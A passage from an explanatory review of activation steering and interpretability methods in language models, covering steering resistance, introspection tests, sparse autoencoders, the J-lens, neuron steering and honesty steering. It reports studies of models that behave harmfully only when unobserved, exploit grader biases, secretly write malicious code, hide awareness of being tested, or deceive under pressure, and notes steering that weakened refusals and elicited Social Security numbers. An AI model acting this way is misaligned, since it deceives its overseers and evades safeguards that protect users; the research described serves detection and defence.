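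Harabor and colleagues also found that their vector worked no better than random directions. The same comparison is useful for studying side effects. Researchers can give a model ordinary questions that need written answers, first without steering, then with the concept vector, then with a random vector of the same length. If both vectors lower accuracy equally, the steering is probably too strong. If only the concept vector lowers it, that vector may contain something besides the concept, and better extraction prompts might help.

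### Answers that return to the question

A steered model can also drop the concept partway through an answer. In one case from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Alex McKenzie, Keenan Pepper and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second lost marks partly for a stray reference to Snell's law, an optics law.

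The researchers used 38 harmless requests for explanations, on topics such as mathematics and housekeeping, and steered the responses with sparse-autoencoder features unrelated to the requests. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split a response into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again.

While steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) each improved this way in less than 1% of responses. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Restarts were most common at a strength slightly below the usual setting, because weaker steering gave the model little to correct and stronger steering made the text too repetitive to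 recover.

Off-topic text is enough to make the large model restart its answer, so restarts under steering don't show that the model detects the vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the openings of steered answers into a fresh run with no steering. The model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, restarts were rarer, at 2% to 3%, and only about 50% of them improved the answer.

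It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a correction. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful text before it, and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The researchers attribute about half of the improvement to recent on-topic text. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic passage, or from something inside the model.

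However, the comparison is biased towards the model's own corrections. It used 447 episodes that counted as recoveries because the last attempt scored higher than the first, while the continuations in the other two conditions did not have to pass any such test. This selection could explain part of the gap.

There is some evidence that particular features contribute to recovery. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers shuffled onto the wrong one. Setting these features to zero cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero did not lower it. The researchers do not claim to have found a circuit that monitors the topic, because some of the 26 were more active in off-topic text and others less, and their automatic labels are unreliable.

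An instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such an instruction in a system prompt may therefore counteract steering. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

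McKenzie and colleagues list several limits. They steered at only one block. Vectors computed from Wikipedia text gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not specific to sparse autoencoders, but the researchers did not test vectors from probes. They tested five models from two families, which is too few to tell whether size, architecture or training makes the difference. All the requests were harmless, and the researchers leave open whether models would also resist steering towards harmful content or towards honesty.

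The 512-concept test would probably never reveal this behaviour, because its short answers leave little room for the model to change course. Its questions also invite the concept. For example, a model steered towards fear of marriage is asked what scares it, so it can answer the question without dropping the fear. A better test would generate long answers to unrelated requests and grade the beginning and end of each separately. Searching for phrases such as "wait" finds only explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge to find silent recoveries, but it gave its top-scoring samples an average of 8.2, while people gave them 3.3, so a person should read some of the answers too.

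### Will steering stop working on stronger models?

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* draws on the same study. Its author argues that steering must be strong enough to stop the model recovering but not so strong that it ruins the model's abilities, and that this range may shrink as models improve until no strength works. The author is mainly concerned about plans to use steering to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

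To test the idea, the author asked Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the author measured how often the model answered "owl" and how well it did on five simple Python questions. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left some coding ability intact. The larger models became incoherent before they gave it. Questions about a capital city and a planet showed a similar trend on the three smaller models.

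This is suggestive, but five coding questions measure ability only coarsely, and three factual questions are very few. The bird vector was also flawed because it pushed away from "hawk" instead of the correct answer. The other two vectors did push away from the correct answer, so this flaw cannot explain the whole pattern. The choice of block could matter more, as it did for Billa's factual vectors, and one reply to the post recommends steering more layers.

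The author also doubts that the larger models were actively resisting. They may store facts more redundantly across many layers, which would make any one fact harder to override. Another reply suggests that straight-line steering may push larger models away from their ordinary activations and that better methods could fix this. The author agrees this is possible but points out that safety plans would then depend on finding a better steering method for each new generation of models.

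Other evidence on how model size affects steering is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition became less effective on larger Llama 2 models. Beaglehole and colleagues found that steering worked better on larger models in newer Llama families, although their ranking changed when later work improved the extraction. In the Auto Steer test, the 70-billion-parameter model showed more of the requested behaviour than the small one and lost less accuracy. A shrinking range would produce the opposite result, unless the default setting was gentler on the large model.

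These results can all be true because the tasks differ. The caracara question has a correct answer that the vector must overcome, while a question about the scariest thing in the world does not. Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest model to steer under the *Science* paper's settings. It also had the highest recovery rate in McKenzie and colleagues' study, where it visibly recovered in only about one response in 26. The evidence supports a warning about using simple vectors to make large models assert falsehoods about well-known facts, but it is much too thin to predict that steering towards moods, styles or fears will stop working.

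To test whether the range of usable steering strengths is shrinking across models, a researcher can plot two curves against strength for each model, one for success at steering toward the concept and one for accuracy on unrelated questions. If no strength gives acceptable results on both, steering has failed in practice. A poor concept vector produces the same result, so the researcher needs to check the extraction before attributing the failure to the model.

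### Models that report a planted concept

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tests whether a model can detect changes to its activations. The method, concept injection, combines steering with a question about the model's internal state. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens it to "targeted digital neurosurgery".

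Lindsey computed vectors for 50 random words. For "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The test prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly, because a model that had already written about bread could infer the concept from its own text.

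Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought in 0 of 100 trials. This control is essential because a model that always claimed to detect something would otherwise get credit for every injection. Models with only initial training on text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

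To test whether the vectors simply make "yes" more likely, Lindsey also injected them while asking other yes-or-no questions to which the model normally answers no. The rate of "yes" did not rise. The model detected random vectors only when they were much longer, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. In another version, the prompt invited the model to name any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention an injected concept, such as bread, without claiming to detect it, yet the success rate was still 18%.

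In a related experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally replied that the answer was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced word, the model tended to reply that it had intended the answer, and it made up a reason. Steering can therefore change what a model reports about its answers as well as the answers, which is awkward for anyone who relies on a model's explanations.

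### Rival explanations

The control for "yes" answers is weaker than it seems. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20, whatever the question. If the model would otherwise claim to detect a thought 1% of the time, it would now do so about 17% of the time. For a factual question where "yes" has a probability of 0.01%, the probability would rise to only 0.2%, too small a change to show up in a modest number of trials. The 1% false-alarm rate without injection could also go unnoticed, since 100 trials would produce no false alarms more than a third of the time. After a "yes", the model would often name the right concept because the vector makes the injected word more likely.

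These numbers are invented. Researchers who can read the probabilities directly can run a more sensitive test. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* does this on open-weight models, comparing how much an injection raises the probability of "yes" on the introspection question with how much it raises it on unrelated factual questions. Its author concludes that the models do not meet the conditions for genuine introspection.

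A commenter on another post, *skepticism about introspection in llms*, avoids yes-or-no questions by injecting a vector into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A bias towards "yes" can't improve accuracy on this test, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The commenter reports that accuracy rises with model size and regards this as proof that models can access their internal states.

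That conclusion is too strong, because the model may only be detecting that one sentence is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. They suggest that models succeed through a general ability to detect anomalies. In their view, a test of introspection must require the model to use information that is unavailable from the input and to represent its own state, not merely react to it. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not directly show that models represent their own states.

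Models do seem able to detect injected vectors. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-authored, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. The effect was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it had learned in later training. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injected vectors with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. But training on detection alone helped little with naming, and neither kind of training helped much when the model had to control a concept internally. Detection may therefore be a narrow skill that a model can learn without any wider awareness of its own states.

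In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much the rival explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks these explanations generally undermine the case for introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models, which outsiders cannot inject with vectors, so Shiller argues that researchers inside the companies have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

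In ordinary steering, it is probably a minor problem if the model notices. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept vector raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept. A steered model might occasionally add a strange remark about its own thoughts, which would look like a stylistic flaw. To find out whether the concept vector causes such remarks, a researcher can count them with the vector, without it and with a random vector of the same length. Asking the model is a poor substitute, since Claude Opus 4.1 answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection.

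## Other ways to find concepts inside a model

Before using RFM, a researcher has to name a concept, such as poetic English, and label prompts for it. This is impossible for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and sorts methods for finding concepts into three families. Input reading compares activations from prompts with and without the concept, as RFM and difference in means do. Output optimisation searches for a change to the activations that produces a wanted output. Unsupervised feature learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, works without labels. Two approaches from 2026, the J-lens and single neurons, take their directions from the model's own computation and don't fit neatly into any of these families.

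### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few feature directions, chosen from a very large set. In its simplest form, it turns an activation $a$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a unit vector in the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i z_i$ small over a large collection of text. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises the total strength of the features.

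Suppose the activations have two numbers and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is the sum of 1.2 times the first direction and 1.6 times the second, for a total strength of 2.8. It is also twice the third direction, for a total strength of 2. Training favours the second description because its total strength is lower. If (0.6, 0.8) happens to be the direction for poetic English, the network has found it without anyone specifying that concept in advance.

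Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and found the Golden Gate Bridge feature later used to make Golden Gate Claude. They also found features for famous people, cities and type signatures in program code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures.

The main drawback is having to train the second network, though people have already published trained ones for many open-weight models. The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this conversion into computing power is hard to get right,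 and the estimate is two years old. Steering can avoid the loss by adding a feature's direction to the original activation. But the autoencoder has no features for whatever it fails to reconstruct, which may include the concept somebody wants.

Even a good autoencoder may have no feature for a particular concept. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a forum post about a different method, collects the evidence for this. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random numbers, and Leask and colleagues found that features are often incomplete and can be broken down further. An autoencoder might have one feature for fear and another for buttons, but none for fear of buttons. A researcher can search the automatic descriptions of the features, but those are often wrong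 or too narrow. The researcher can instead check which features respond to prompts with the concept and not to prompts without it, but this requires labelled prompts, which the autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

Steering with features can also have side effects. In one Anthropic test, some features that seemed related to gender bias also changed age bias considerably, but one "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without clearly harming the abilities tested. On *AXBENCH*, sparse autoencoders steered less well than difference in means, so they are a poor first choice for a concept that one can already describe and label.

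Sparse autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows what the concept is. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave, starting with the features whose activity had changed most. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, to partly replicate OpenAI's earlier findings. The researchers subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, then looked for the features that best matched the difference. These included features for villains and for gaslighting. Here, difference in means provided the direction, and the autoencoder helped the researchers interpret it.

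Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a newer method that explains activations in sentences. They train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked these cases with other methods. Training two copies of a large model also takes much more compute than a few hundred forward passes.

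### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens requires no labels and gives one vector per block for every token in the model's vocabulary, so every word that is a single token already has a vector.

Billa's test, described earlier, applied the model's readout layer directly to activations from earlier blocks. This works badly in early blocks because later ones still have to transform the activation. The J-lens corrects for the transformation by measuring it. If a program changes an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ slightly, the activations after the last block also change, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Averaging it over many tokens and 1,000 prompts gives

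$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The J-lens vector for a word is that word's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the matrix the readout layer uses to score words.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the readout scores the word "poem" by the second number alone. On average, raising the first number by one after block 10 raises the second number of the final activation by 0.5, while raising the second by one raises it by only 0.1. The J-lens vector for "poem" at block 10 is therefore (0.5, 0.1). It gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 1.6 and (1, 3) a score of 0.8, whereas Billa's test would have ranked (1, 3) higher.

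Unlike RFM, which takes its gradients from a small predictor and keeps opposite slopes from cancelling, the J-lens uses gradients from the language model itself. It deliberately lets them cancel, because a direction that makes "poem" more likely in one context and less likely in another isn't a general disposition to say "poem". As a result, adding a small amount of a J-lens vector is guaranteed to raise the word's score on average over the prompts used to compute the vector, which isn't true of RFM. This guarantee doesn't cover the large pushes that steering usually requires.

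The researchers tested whether models reason with these vectors or only use them to choose the next word. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared near the top of the J-lens scores in the middle blocks, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

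A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so not every word has a vector that the model depends on.

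In another experiment, the researchers computed concept vectors for single words from averages, much as Lindsey had done for "bread", and split each one into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then used each part, at the same strength, to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-lens part, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with single J-lens vectors. Most of an averaged vector may therefore do little to make a model name the concept, although it could still affect tone or style.

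The J-lens also seems to miss some of what a model does automatically. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was answering a question about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so this doesn't show that the same vectors would fail if added at every token. It does suggest that the word for a language and the habit of writing in it can be separate in a model. The Mandarin vector from the first version of the *Science* paper clearly affected the habit.

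Since most vectors stand for one token, "fear of marriage" has no vector of its own. Adding the vectors for "fear" and "marriage" may produce a text about both that doesn't express a fear of marriage. The paper offers extensions for longer phrases. The scores are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with J-lens vectors for a few words related to each behaviour. This worked well for simple behaviours such as writing everything in capitals. The vectors were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words cannot express, and they made the model prone to hallucinations. This was one person's test, run on a laptop with a very small model, but the results are what one would expect from vectors that stand for single words.

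Outsiders can't run the Claude experiments, but Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, in a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes an average Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that produce noise. In their tests, the lens found the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, and they released the code and several ready-made lenses.

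### Steering with a single neuron

The small network in each block contains thousands of neurons, and Qwen3-8B has 442,368 in total. Each neuron computes a number from the current activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activation. The number acts as a detector and the vector changes the activation, so each neuron is already a small steering device.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether these ready-made vectors are useful in open-weight models. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose a neuron for each concept, based on the passages that activate the neuron most, an automatic description of it, and the words that the J-lens gives for its output vector. The chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful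 text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

One neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests why neurons may be easier to use for steering than for detecting concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at when the neuron fires would see two unrelated subjects, and its automatic description doesn't mention "John". It would be a poor detector of either subject, but its output is the same for both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning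 in most layers.

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. The pushes were very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of an activation and falling to as little as half that length only if the reply was incoherent. Random vectors of that length might also produce some odd identities. In a rerun of 580 clear cases with the prompts batched differently, 536 came out the same. The library is a convenient place to look for personas, but it covers only one question, and a judge model wrote all the labels without any human checks.

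### Are neurons legible?

Shone and Dunlap's approach would have seemed unpromising a few years earlier. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers took such mixtures as evidence of superposition, which was the main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

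In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, argues that the field misread it. Two studies from 2023 had been especially discouraging. In one, the median neuron of a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the other, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron can push in either direction along its vector, and each direction counts as a pole.)

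The essay attributes the older results to weak tools and old architectures. InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixtures as neurons that started with one function and gained related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that the essay also claims sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that is right, much of the cost of training them was unnecessary.

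The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata admits, both about how weak an activation can be and still count, and about what counts as one thing. Someone who has watched the neuron develop would see "do it yourself" as a related job, but someone who sees only the final neuron might see an arbitrary mixture.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, provides firmer measurements. The model studied was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its small networks for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those networks raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model identified with 95% accuracy which passages would make it fire. That test was fairly easy, because the other passages were random text. In a harder test, the judge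 simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far these results extend, measuring how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Following everything a model does with one token therefore means reading many more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is perfectly clear.

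*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations of AlexNet than neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata could reasonably reply that its architecture is the problem.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for steering. Someone who wants a vector for "John" needs one neuron with a clear output, whether 90% or 50% of the others are interpretable. The dispute matters more for auditing, because an unexplained neuron could be the important one.

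### Vectors from one example

Optimisation can produce a steering vector from a single prompt $x$ and a target text $y$. A program starts with an arbitrary vector $v$, adds it to the activations at one block, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model is as likely as possible to produce the target:

$$v^\ast = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert \le c}\; \log p\,(y \mid x, v)$$

The limit $c$ stops the vector from growing too long. The program can also minimise the probability of an unwanted text, or do both at once. Unlike RFM, this requires backward passes through the language model, repeated many times for each vector.

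The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that such vectors can affect a model's behavior on many other prompts. One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios only when the scenario implied that nobody was watching. The best vector came from one scenario in which the model behaved well. Subtracting it changed the model's choice from harmful to harmless in 83.4% of the scenarios where the model would have misbehaved, and adding it changed the choice from harmless to harmful in 93.4% of the others. Contrastive activation addition could not steer the model both toward and away from harmful choices when it used only prompts on which the model behaved well, because subtracting its vector also caused harmful choices.

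These figures are impressive for one example, but they come from the best of several vectors, and the model only had to choose between A and B. Results depended heavily on the training example. In a test of a different behaviour, only 3 of 24 vectors succeeded on more than 70% of the test prompts. The post sensibly suggests trying each vector on a few more prompts first, so one example isn't quite enough.

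An open-ended test gave a more ambiguous result. If someone starts Gemma 2 2B's answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Vectors optimised on one example and difference in means both removed phrases such as "Just kidding!", but the model still gave the correct information afterwards, without any warning that it had changed course.

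*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason to be careful when interpreting an optimised vector. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task, such as negative sentiment, at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Both results contradict the usual view that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that a sum of vectors means both concepts at once.

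Hewitt's training was designed to produce this behaviour, which could make the vectors seem artificial. Hewitt fairly replies that averages of activations are strange objects too, and that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector. Still, the experiments show only that the behaviour is possible, not how often it happens with vectors from RFM or difference in means. The sentiment vector from customer reviews, for example, changed the average rating smoothly over its whole range. A vector tested at one strength or on its own should still be retested before it is used at another strength or in a mixture.

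### Choosing a method

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, and the J-lens and one-example vectors also need gradients. Researchers can get both from an open-weight model, so the choice of method then depends on what they already know.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Computing | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, difference in means | Labelled prompts, often 50 to 400 | One forward pass per prompt | A vector per block for a named concept | 512 concepts on Llama models |
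| One-example vector | One prompt and a target text | Repeated backward passes for each vector | A vector for one behaviour | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and others |
| J-lens | A word, or nothing when only reading | Backward passes on 1,000 prompts, once per model | A vector per block for every token in the vocabulary | Claude 4.5 models, Qwen3-1.7B |
| Single neurons | A description to search for | No training, but a search | Ready-made vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen models and others |
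| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing at first, then a search | Training a second network, unless one exists | Many features to interpret | Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and others |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing | Training two copies of the model | Descriptions in plain text | Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Opus 4.6 |

If the concept has a name and it is easy to write prompts with and without it, supervised vectors are the best choice. They take little compute, they can capture a phrase such as "fear of marriage" as a whole, and researchers have tested them on far more concepts than the J-lens or one-example vectors. Among supervised methods, difference in means is worth trying first because it takes a few lines of code, and RFM is worth the small extra effort if the labels are graded. For a concept that fits in one word, a J-lens vector or a neuron may be quicker if someone has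 already published the lens or the neuron descriptions for that model. An optimised vector makes sense when there is one good example and no obvious way to get more.

Supervised vectors help little with a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Two leading teams now put more weight on practical problems of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour that models do not put into words and finding its causes.

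In the J-lens paper, for example, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens scores of a model trained to exploit its grader's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in those of a model trained to write malicious code. Nobody had to supply these words in advance. After finding such a word, a researcher can write prompts with and without the suspected behaviour, compute a supervised vector from them, and test on new prompts whether the vector detects or changes the behaviour.

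## Access, misuse and uses for safety

Anyone who can read and change a model's activations can compute concept vectors and use them to steer it. That includes anyone with an open-weight model and the hardware to run it. According to UC San Diego, the team expects the method to work on any open-source model, perhaps even those small enough to run on a laptop.

The companies that run closed models can do the same, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. Their customers normally get only the model's text output, which is why the team could not test Claude. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. This changes the weights, but the customers still can't see the activations or add to them.

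A vector from an open-weight model is not directly useful in a closed one, because each model arranges its activations differently. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study because their providers monitor and control how people use them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

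### The Social Security numbers

In the team's experiments, steering also weakened models' refusals and brought out harmful or false content.

Steered models produced US Social Security numbers. The first version of the paper reports that outside verification services judged ten numbers in a row to be valid, but a year later UC San Diego wrote that it was unclear whether the numbers were real or fabricated. Both accounts can be accurate, because "valid" can mean several things.

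The weakest check looks only at the format. A Social Security number has nine digits. The first three can't be 000, 666 or anything from 900 up, the middle two can't be 00, and the last four can't be 0000. The share of all nine-digit strings that satisfy these rules is

$$\frac{898}{1000} \times \frac{99}{100} \times \frac{9999}{10000} \approx 0.889$$

Ten random strings would therefore all pass about 31% of the time ($0.889^{10}$). A model that has learned the format from its training text would do better than random, so ten passes at this level would not be evidence that it had memorised numbers.

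A stricter service might check whether the government has ever issued the number. If the government had issued half of all well-formed numbers, ten random ones would all pass about once in a thousand attempts. Luck would then be a less likely explanation for ten passes, although a model could pass more often by favouring ranges in which most numbers have been issued. An invented number can also belong to somebody by coincidence.

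A model could still have memorised real Social Security numbers. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* notes that researchers have found them in some training data. A number would be better evidence of memorisation if it appeared in the model's own training text, or if the model gave it with the name of its actual holder.

The first version also reports valid email addresses and social media links. These are probably stronger evidence of memorisation than the numbers, since a random string of letters is very unlikely to match a real account. But a model could guess some of them by combining a name with a common pattern.

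### Steering away from deception

The May 2025 revision reports using steering to reduce misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers do not want. The deception examples in the first version instead make Llama less truthful. A negative control coefficient should in principle reverse this, but the effect may not be the same size in both directions.

*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025), a study by other researchers, tested models that write out their reasoning, using threats or role-play to give them a motive to deceive. Its steering vectors could either induce or suppress deception.

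The forum post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a more thorough attempt at suppression. For each of 50 scenarios, the researchers gave a model the same user prompt under two system prompts, one aligned and one malicious, and saved its activations averaged over all the tokens in each reply. They then used logistic regression to compute a direction for honesty from the model's own answers instead of prewritten text.

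The researchers then tested the direction in situations outside its training data. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. The direction also reduced deception in the party game *Among Us*, in which some players have to lie about who they are.

These are good results for 50 scenarios, but most of the dishonesty used in training and testing came from an instruction or an assigned role. The malicious system prompts stood in for a model that has become deceptive without being told to. Such a model might represent its deception differently, and there would be no honest version to compare it with. The researchers also restored honesty in one model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning, which somewhat reduces this concern.

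Steering towards honesty could also change other behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) introduced a framework for testing such side effects and found that steering one safety-related behaviour can shift others, such as how much a model flatters the user.

Steering can protect the users of a hosted model from the model's own faults, because the company running it can add an honesty vector, for example, to every conversation. But it can't protect the public from someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it, because that person can leave the vector out.

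### Searching for biases and weaknesses before release

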